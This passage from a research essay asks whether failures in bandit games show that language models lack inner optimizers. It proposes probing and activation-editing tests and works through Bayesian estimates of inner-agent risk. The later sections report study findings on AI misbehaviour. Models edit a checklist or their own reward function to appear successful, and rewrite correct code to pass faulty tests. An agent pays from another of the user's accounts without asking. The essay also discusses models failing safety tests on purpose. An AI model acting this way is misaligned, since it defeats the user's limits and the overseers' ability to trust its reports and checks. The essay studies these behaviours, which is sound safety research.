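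The test with rounds remaining needs a large contrast to be useful. Take again button A, with its known average of 0.55, and the untried button B. With one round left, A is the right choice, and with two rounds left, trying B gains only about 0.01 points, which a model could easily miss. With 50 rounds left, pressing A every time yields 27.5 points on average. A player who tries B five times and then keeps whichever button looks better expects

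5 × 0.5 + 45 × 0.632 ≈ 30.9.

The figure of 0.632 is the average value of whichever button looks better after those five tries. A model that presses A in both cases either doesn't look ahead or does it very badly.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a model that repeats the wrong press when rewards arrive late may be following a shortcut or may have lost track of which press earned which reward. An experimenter can check by giving the model the same record and asking which button earned each reward. If it answers correctly but still presses the wrong button, losing track doesn't explain the failure.

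Even a model that succeeds may have learned a separate shortcut for games in which it should lose, because developers train assistants to follow all sorts of instructions. A network might also search for the best button solely to predict an impatient player's mistake. Its behavior would then match the column for imitation, even though P3 was true of it. Behavior can show which parts of the prompt affect a choice, but we have to look at the network's activations to find out whether it compares options.

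### A protocol for finding search inside the network

The protocol has four steps. It works best with a model that must name a button immediately, without written reasoning.

1. Find values for the buttons the model doesn't choose. The experimenter shows the model many records and trains a probe, a simple program that predicts a quantity from the network's activations, to estimate each button's average reward. Search requires a value for every candidate. Imitation may also produce them, as estimates of what the player would think. A shortcut needs much less, perhaps only the last button that paid.

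2. Alter one value and see whether the choice follows. If green leads and the experimenter raises the represented value of red above it, a searching model should press red. If the experimenter lowers green's value, the model should move to the second-best button. Imitation predicts the same if the network works out the player's choice by comparing values. With a shortcut, the edits should do nothing or cause errors unrelated to the buttons' records.

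3. Swap the represented objective. The experimenter compares the activations for "get the highest total" and "get the lowest total", then puts one set in place of the other without changing the prompt. In a search, the values should stay the same while the choice moves to the button with the lowest value. If the network is imitating a player, swapping the representation of the player should also change the choice. A shortcut has no separate objective to swap.

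4. Repeat the edits on new tasks, with the same probes. The experimenter can change the story and the number of buttons, and then the game itself. A general search should use the same representations of value throughout. Representations tied to a persona should carry over only while the persona stays the same, and shortcuts should need new probes for each kind of game.

In the first step, the probe may detect the network's preference for a button rather than its estimate of the button's value. The probe should therefore also work on records where the two differ, such as those in which a rarely pressed button has the highest average reward. The work on temporal-difference features in Llama 3 did not reach the second step, which is to alter the value of a single action.

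### Why a readable value may not affect the choice

A probe can read information that the network never uses. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) developed a method for editing a model's representations of quantities that vary by degree, as the value of a button does. They tested it on verb bias, the tendency of a verb to appear in one sentence structure rather than another. Raising or lowering the represented bias changed the model's preferred structure accordingly. The same activations encoded error signals that could have driven learning from context, but these had no causal effect on the sentences the model produced. A feature that resembles a temporal-difference error could likewise have no effect on the model's choices.

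*Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines the corresponding gap between values and choices in a grid game and a simulated online shop. It compares two ways of altering a value. One adds the direction the probe uses to read the value. The other, Natural Value Transport, adds the change in activations that normally accompanies a change in value. Later layers may not respond to the direction that is best for reading a value, so the second step of the protocol should try both methods.

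Edits can also change a choice just by disrupting the network. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering toward a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering equally strongly in a random direction. Replacing the activations for 12 consecutive tokens with those from another run changed the action in 25.0% of cases and produced the intended one in 20.8%. Skipping one component of the network changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, though this edit wasn't aimed at any particular action. An experimenter should therefore count only the changes that lead to the intended button.

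The experimenters knew of no direction that would reliably steer this model, so the 3.6% isn't evidence against search. A failed edit may mean that the value plays no part in the choice, or that the editing method doesn't work. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered a model's choice between two options along a direction running from pain to pleasure. It could tell these explanations apart because steering along a direction aligned with the output had large effects, which showed that the method worked. Steering along the pain–pleasure direction had a modest effect when the edits were large and an effect close to zero when they were small. Very large edits are weaker evidence, since they may put the network into states that no prompt would produce.

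Some tests have succeeded. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along a direction associated with the payoffs in two-player games. The effect on their preferences was weak and selective, and it was strongest in two Qwen models when the payoffs alone identified the better action. In the nine games where one action was better whatever the opponent did, steering always moved both models toward that action. This shows the models using a payoff, but these games also require the least thought about the opponent's choice.

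*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) claims a clearer causal effect of beliefs on actions in Llama and Gemma. Its edits covered a wide range of layers and started in the first half of the model's written reasoning. The experimenters chose the edit strength on a separate set of examples, looking for the smallest disturbance with a measurable effect. The second step of the protocol may therefore need edits in many layers at once, and finding no effect after editing a single layer is only weak evidence that beliefs don't affect actions.

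### A worked case in a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids with walls toward a goal square. The model saw the whole grid and chose one step at a time. An ordinary search program calculated the best moves for comparison.

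The model does not learn from rewards in this task, so the study bears on P3 but not P1. The researchers chose fully visible grids because models explored partly hidden ones poorly. GPT-5.1 with reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B both walked into known dead ends and backtracked needlessly when part of the grid was hidden. Their written reasoning was mostly about the current position and included little about earlier moves.

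For the behavioral tests, the researchers rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This counts against shortcuts that depend on the layout, such as a tendency to move right.

The next test added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs.

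Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. That association could be a shortcut, but a model imitating a typical player of such games would also pick up keys. The prompt's explanation of what keys were for may also have drawn the model toward them. A search for the shortest path should ignore the key, unless the represented objective gives the key some value. So the test shows that something besides the stated goal affects the moves, but it doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

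Arghal and colleagues next trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. The goal and the model's position appeared as blurs, on average less than two steps from their true locations.

This let the researchers check whether the model's wrong moves made sense given the map it seemed to be using. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model pursues its goal with a poor map. But of the moves that were wrong in the reconstructed grid, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were right in the real one. This weakens the first reading, because a model planning on the reconstructed map should rarely make such moves. The network probably has better information about the grid than the probe could recover.

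Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations recorded after the model's written reasoning, and 41.5% of the time using activations from before the reasoning. With the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But paths through a grid often continue in a straight line, so a guess that repeated the first move would be a fairer comparison.

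For the causal test, the researchers moved the goal or the player so that no move was best in both the old and the new grid. They used only cases in which the model chose correctly in both. Then they copied activations from one run into the other. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once, at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer, changed the move to fit the copied grid. As a control, they copied activations between grids with the same best move, and the model's move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

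Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the network a different prompt, so it confirms that the model responds to the grid but doesn't locate any comparison of moves. The failures from copying single layers don't show that the model doesn't use the map either, because the other layers still carry the original grid.

The study completed only part of the protocol's first step. Arghal and colleagues found representations of a map, a rough plan and an estimate of the distance to the goal that was off by about three steps, but no separate values for the moves that the model rejected. They did not alter any values or swap the objective, and they say that the causal link between these representations and the model's behavior has not yet been established.

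### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no test of this kind can be objective. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Part of their argument concerns behavioral tests, such as measuring how well we can predict a mouse's moves by assuming that it wants cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and wandering looks the same as pursuit. They regard this as a technical problem that researchers could fix. The same problem arises in the button game if all the arms give the same reward, which is easy to avoid.

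Deciding how precisely to state the goal is harder. The mouse may want cheese, this piece of cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. A model that presses green may be pursuing reward, the digit 1 on the next line, the user's approval, or a story in which the player wins. An experiment can distinguish two goals only if they would lead to different actions in some situation. For example, the experimenter can separate reward from the digit 1 by announcing that 0 now counts as a win. There will always be goals that no test has yet separated, like those of the agent in the mazes with red doors. This limits what we can say about the objective, but it matters less for P3, which requires only some represented score that the model uses to compare its options.

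Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a network, because two systems can realize the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect a single goal detector to work on every network. The protocol doesn't depend on one, because it involves fitting new probes to each network, using activations instead of weights, and testing a value by changing it and observing the effect.

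In another of their examples, a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They conclude that the environment partly defines a goal and that the agent need not fully encode it. Under the 2019 definition, though, the mesa-objective is the criterion the system itself uses. For this mouse, that is yellowness, even if cheese is the only yellow thing in its maze.

The objection is right that no experiment can decide whether picking the larger of two values counts as "search", or whether written reasoning counts as part of the model. Researchers have to settle these points by definition, preferably before they see the results. But once they have fixed the edit and the prompt, they can measure objectively whether the model presses red.

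Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather study how goal-directed behavior arises in realistic simulations with several agents. Such simulations could reveal dangerous behavior that no button game would. But they can't replace the protocol, because a simulation that records only behavior can't distinguish a model that runs UCB from a table that lists UCB's choices.

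## What bandit failures say about the risk of an inner agent

Inner-agent risk is the chance that training produces a model pursuing an objective of its own that its developers did not intend. Nobody has yet carried out the full protocol on a language model in a bandit game, so any conclusions about inner agents from these games have to rest mostly on how models play. Many models play badly, and one that can't find the best of five buttons may seem unlikely to be pursuing an objective of its own.

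### The reassuring argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Prompted models fail at simple bandit problems.
2. A model with an inner optimizer would succeed at them.
3. So prompted models probably have no inner optimizer.
4. So the risk of an inner agent is low.

Step 1 is true of most models that researchers have tested in full games, but we don't know whether it is true of the strongest reasoning models of 2026.

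Step 2 is false as it stands. Greedy is an optimizer, at least in the minimal sense, yet it abandons the best arm in nearly half its games. A network could contain a search as crude as Greedy. It could also contain a better search that works from bad estimates, because the network is poor at averaging a long list of rewards. Or its search could maximize something other than the reward in the prompt.

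Step 3 can still hold in a weaker form. If a model with an inner optimizer is merely less likely to fail than one without, then a failure is some evidence against an inner optimizer, though we still need to determine how much.

Step 4 relies on the assumption that an unintended objective is dangerous only if the model searches for ways to achieve it. A model could also pursue an objective through learned habits, without searching. Later models could contain an inner optimizer even if the models tested so far do not.

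### Missing skill and missing pursuit

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the necessary skill, or because it has the skill and doesn't fully use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

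(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result).

A model that does as well as its skills allow scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure each one as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To find out how well the model can measure, the experimenters first gave it the sole task of estimating one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a player who makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose there are five blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated player averages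 17.2 cm and the model's own towers average 16.1 cm, the model's goal-directedness is

(16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5.

In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others that involved planning and building. Most of the models did worse than their skills allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall was small enough to have been due to chance.

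The models fell short mainly in gathering information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

The longer task filled more of the models' context, but that doesn't explain most of the shortfall. When the experimenters led the Gemini models through the separate steps one after another in a single long context, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when the experimenters told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its skills allowed.

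These results give the reassuring argument some support. The models in this study could have taken more measurements and didn't, which suggests they were not pursuing the prompted goal very hard. If they had explored badly only because they couldn't do the statistics, we could infer nothing from their failures about what they pursue.

However, Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring the same block ten times. A model that strongly pursued brevity as its own goal would also have scored badly. So a low score is reassuring only if it means that the model pursues no goal strongly, and it could instead mean that the model is pursuing a different goal.

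*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation with newer models, splitting the loss from a bad decision into a part due to wrong beliefs and a part due to not acting on the model's beliefs. For example, suppose a doctor loses 7 points for treating a healthy patient and 3 for failing to treat a sick one, so that treatment is right if the chance of illness is above 0.7. If the true chance is 0.8, treating loses 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 points on average, and not treating loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. A model that doesn't treat therefore loses 1 more point than it had to. That loss is due to a wrong belief if the model put the chance at 0.6, and to not acting on its belief if it correctly put the chance at 0.8.

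The models had to infer a probability from a table of past cases and then choose an action. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 made no serious errors when it could reason at medium length. Without reasoning, it lost a lot of reward, mostly by choosing actions that didn't fit the probability it had reported. Even when the experimenters stated the probability, GPT-5.5 chose the action that followed from it only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably with reasoning. A model with the same weights can therefore look like a poor decision-maker or a nearly perfect one, depending on whether it reasons before it answers. Each decision was independent of the others, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would accept a worse reward now to learn something useful for later.

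### An agent with other aims

An inner agent's objective may have nothing to do with buttons. It could neglect the game, since the reward is only a digit in a text. It could also play well, because doing what users ask might help it get what it wants. Or it could fail on purpose. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned internal goals might behave well, or fail a safety test, when that is useful to it.

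Deliberate failure seems a far-fetched explanation for the bandit results. GPT-4 played much better once its prompt included a summary of the game so far and a reminder to reason, as we'd expect if it found the task hard. But even without deliberate failure, an agent with an unintended objective could play at almost any level, because it might neglect the game or cooperate. The game is therefore a poor test for hidden aims.

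The game is a better test of general optimizing ability, which also matters for the risk. An agent with a hidden aim would still have to gather information, compare its options and act on the comparison, so a model that can't pursue any goal competently can't pursue a hidden one competently either. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI that uses unethical or unsafe means to achieve a long-term goal.

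That conclusion holds only if the ability is general, and it may not be. Leela's chess network looks several moves ahead but would be useless in the button game. A language model trained heavily on programming could be good at searching for working code and still give up on a button after one bad draw. It also wouldn't need to explore much if training had already taught it enough about its situation.

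### Prompt-bound and lasting goals

If a model did play bandit games perfectly, whether we should worry that it was an agent would depend on how long its goal lasts. A goal is prompt-bound if the model pursues it only while the prompt supplies it, and lasting if the model pursues it under many different prompts, including ones that never mention it. A model that finds the best button when told to win and the worst one when told to lose may be an excellent optimizer, but its goal is prompt-bound.

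A goal that depends on the prompt is easier to control than a lasting one, because the user can change it by editing the text, and a conversation with a different prompt won't share it. A lasting goal would be present in every copy of the model, including copies doing work where nobody thought to look for it. It might not belong to the assistant persona, since Marks and colleagues leave open whether something outside the persona has goals.

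Training can reward a model for cheating without teaching it to cheat in general. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles that a program checked. During training, the prompt described a loophole that would make the program accept any answer, and the models used it almost every time. When the description was removed after training, the cheating almost disappeared.

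This is encouraging, but the test removed the instructions for cheating along with the suggestion that cheating was acceptable. A model that still had some tendency to cheat might not have rediscovered the method without those instructions. In a stricter test, researchers would reveal the loophole to the model but ask for honest solutions.

### Working out the update

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a failure should change an estimate. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Suppose we start with a 0.20 chance that a given model has an inner optimizer, meaning a search it can use for goals in general. If it has one, its chance of failing the bandit test is 0.6, because the search may be crude, work from bad estimates or be aimed at something else. If it has none, its chance of failing is 0.9. After a failure, the chance that it has an inner optimizer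 is

(0.20 × 0.6) / (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 0.14.

The estimate falls only from 0.20 to 0.14, mainly because we expected the failure. With these numbers, 84% of models would fail.

The result depends heavily on the two chances of failure. The table keeps the starting estimate at 0.20 and varies them.

| Chance of failure with an inner optimizer | Chance of failure without one | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a success |
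|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The top row corresponds to the reassuring argument, in which an inner optimizer almost always succeeds. A single failure then lowers the estimate to 0.03. Anyone who thinks an inner optimizer could easily be crude, or indifferent to the prompted reward, should use something closer to the row with 0.8, where a failure hardly changes the estimate.

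A success seems to be stronger evidence, since in the original example it would raise the estimate from 0.20 to 0.50. But that is the probability of an inner optimizer, not of an inner agent with an unintended objective. Suppose that one in ten inner optimizers has a lasting goal its developers didn't intend, and that having such a goal doesn't affect how well the model plays. The risk of an inner agent is then 0.02 before the test, 0.014 after a failure and 0.05 after a success. Even after a perfect score, the model would most likely search only for what the prompt asks for, or not search at all.

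Models can also succeed for other reasons. A small model trained on UCB's games plays about as well as UCB, and training text contains many explanations of bandit problems. If models without an inner optimizer succeed fairly often through such shortcuts, the bottom row of the table applies, and a success raises the estimate only to 0.25.

### Why ten failures are not ten pieces of evidence

Most of the bandit studies tried many prompts on each model. If every failure were independent evidence, we could apply Bayes' rule once for each prompt. Each failure in the original example multiplies the odds of an inner optimizer by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Ten failures would cut the odds from 1:4 to about 1:230, and the probability would drop from 0.20 to about 0.004.

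A single weakness can make a model fail under every prompt. In *Semantic Bandits*, for example, ranks in the arms' names misled Qwen3-32B and OLMo in all three stories, about bandits, farming and clothing. Each model's three failures showed the same reliance on names rather than three separate faults.

We can add a shared weakness to the example without changing the chance of failing any single prompt. Suppose a model with an inner optimizer has a 0.5 chance of having a weakness that makes it fail every prompt, and otherwise fails each prompt with probability 0.2. Its overall chance of failing a given prompt is still 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose also that a model without an inner optimizer has a 0.8 chance of having such a weakness, and otherwise fails each prompt with probability 0.5. Its overall chance is still 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

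Ten failures in a row now have a probability of about 0.50 with an inner optimizer and 0.80 without one. The estimate becomes

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.10 / 0.74 ≈ 0.135.

The first failure lowered the estimate from 0.20 to 0.143, and the other nine together lowered it by less than 0.01. A thousand more would make almost no difference, because after a few failures in a row we can be nearly certain that the model has a weakness of this kind. Further failures don't help us determine whether it also has an inner optimizer.

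An experimenter learns more by removing a suspected weakness than by putting the same problem in another story. GPT-4's failures with a table of averages in its prompt are more informative than another ten failures with a raw list, because bad averaging can't explain them. Testing other models also helps, but models from different developers learn from much of the same text and can share a weakness, so their results aren't fully independent.

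### From 2023 chat models to those of 2026

The best-documented failures are from GPT-4 and other chat models of its generation. Developers have since added long written reasoning and much more reinforcement learning, and both could change how a model explores.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with and without reasoning, and compared them with people who had played the same games in earlier studies. One game had two arms with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds. The other had four arms whose averages drifted over 300 rounds, so a player had to keep checking arms that used to be bad.

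Statistical models fitted to the choices separated random exploration, which is choosing unpredictably, from directed exploration, which is choosing an arm because its value is uncertain. Reasoning increased the language models' directed exploration in both games. When the arms' average rewards were fixed, it rose to about the human level. When the averages drifted, the language models directed their exploration less effectively than people did, and people had lower regret than both the language models and the standard algorithms.

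GPT-4 seemed to lack directed exploration in the button game, and that lack is a large part of why the reassuring argument is plausible. If a model can gain this ability by reasoning before it answers, we should be careful about applying results from immediate answers to models that reason. But a test with two arms and ten rounds is easy, and the results with drifting rewards suggest that reasoning reduced the weakness without eliminating it.

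The failures of a model trained mainly to predict text may also be weak evidence about a model trained at length to earn reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that copying the most frequent action in the record is a by-product of training on text, and they propose reinforcement learning as a remedy. In their experiments, it narrowed the gap between knowing and doing and slightly increased exploration.

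Success after such training wouldn't prove that a model had learned to search. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the decisions improved without a matching improvement in the probabilities the models reported. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. But the reported probabilities might not have reflected what the networks computed, so the result doesn't prove that there was a shortcut.

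Reinforcement learning should also raise the starting estimate, since it could give a model a lasting tendency to seek reward. A person could reasonably start at 0.05 for a base model and 0.30 for a model that had extensive reinforcement learning. GPT-4's results in the button game wouldn't justify lowering the second figure much.

### Harm without a lasting goal

Even if step 4 of the reassuring argument were sound, it would cover only the risk of an inner agent. A model can also do harm by pursuing the goal its user gave it. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) studies a form of this called in-context reward hacking. It occurs when a model with fixed weights acts repeatedly on feedback from the world, and both its score on the stated objective and some harmful side effect end up higher than they began.

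In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote social media posts about the news to attract engagement. In each round, another language model judged whether the new post was more engaging than the previous one, and the program started the next attempt from the winner. Over about ten rounds, the posts became more engaging and more toxic. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic posts weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When Pan repeated the experiment with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3, the effect was worse with larger models.

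In another experiment, models operated software for a user in simulated tasks, and some of their commands returned errors. The models got better at working around the errors, and their violations of the user's implicit limits became more severe. In one case, GPT-3.5 had to send someone money, but the account didn't have enough. After several failed attempts, it paid from another of the user's accounts without asking.

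None of this requires a mesa-optimizer. In the experiment with posts, much of the selection happened outside the network, because the program compared the candidates and kept the better one. The model only had to write variations on a successful post. A developer who concluded from bandit failures that a model was harmless would miss this problem.

Repeated feedback can also lead a model to cheat. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested four OpenAI models trained to be helpful and honest for specification gaming, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. After each low-reward attempt, the program showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. In the main task, the model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished.

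GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of the sequences that included reflection. For the other models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%, and the more capable models tended to cheat sooner and more often. GPT-4o was one of them, though it had suffix failures in the button game when it had only the ordinary record. A model can evidently explore five buttons badly and still learn from a low reward that it should try something dishonest. The button game gives it only numbers to reason about, not meaningful text like the checklist's.

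The tasks made cheating look more common than it would be in ordinary use, because no honest answer could earn a high reward. Some models also seemed to be trying to finish the checklist, although the prompt said it was too late. Reflection alone never led any model to tamper with the program that calculated its reward, which was the most serious form of cheating in the study.

Newer findings suggest that the problem persists. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent models, when given faulty tests for computer programs, often changed correct programs to satisfy them. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it. Longer reasoning may not help either, since *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that asking models to reason in writing can increase the internal activity associated with reward hacking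 when the reward is poorly specified, though the study used only one benchmark.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also tested whether training could make such behavior last. They let GPT-4o-mini use reflection to earn high rewards on a series of tasks, then fine-tuned it on the successful attempts. In two of three runs, the resulting model very rarely rewrote its own reward function on a task it had not trained on, without reflecting first. This never happened in the three runs whose training data came from single attempts, but two of those runs stopped early for lack of successful examples, so their models were trained less on cheating.

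A strategy that a model finds in context can affect its later behavior if developers train on the results. The Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* stopped cheating when the prompt changed, while GPT-4o-mini occasionally cheated in a new way. This may be because the Qwen models' training prompt explained the loophole, so they could learn to follow the prompt rather than to look for loopholes. The experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

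### Who should update more, and who less

How much bandit failures should lower an estimate of inner-agent risk depends largely on what an inner agent would need to be dangerous. Someone who thinks it would need broad skill at planning and gathering information should lower their estimate more. The results of Everitt and colleagues give this view some support, because models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. If goal-directedness is a general property of a model, a model that gathers too little information about blocks may also gather too little when the stakes are higher. Everitt and colleagues also raise the possibility that language models are not best understood as agents at all.

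Someone who thinks dangerous abilities can be narrow should update less on these failures. So should anyone who expects inner agents to come from heavy reinforcement learning, because most of the failures come from models that had little of it. Arghal and colleagues are cautious about behavioral tests and conclude that researchers also need to examine a model's internal representations.

There is a fairly good case for updating more on GPT-4 and the models of its time. They explored badly even with help, and most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested didn't fully use their skills. Both findings make it less likely that these models contained a capable, general-purpose agent. Lowering the probability from 0.20 to about 0.14 seems reasonable, and someone who thinks an inner optimizer could do more might go lower.

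GPT-4's failures should barely change an estimate of the risk that a 2026 reasoning model contains an inner agent. The newer model may explore well, and if it does, the first step of the reassuring argument is false for that model. If it still fails after long reasoning, with the averages supplied and the names neutral, that would be better evidence against a general inner optimizer than GPT-4's failures were, because fewer other explanations would remain. It would still be weak evidence about an agent that wanted something other than the reward in the prompt.
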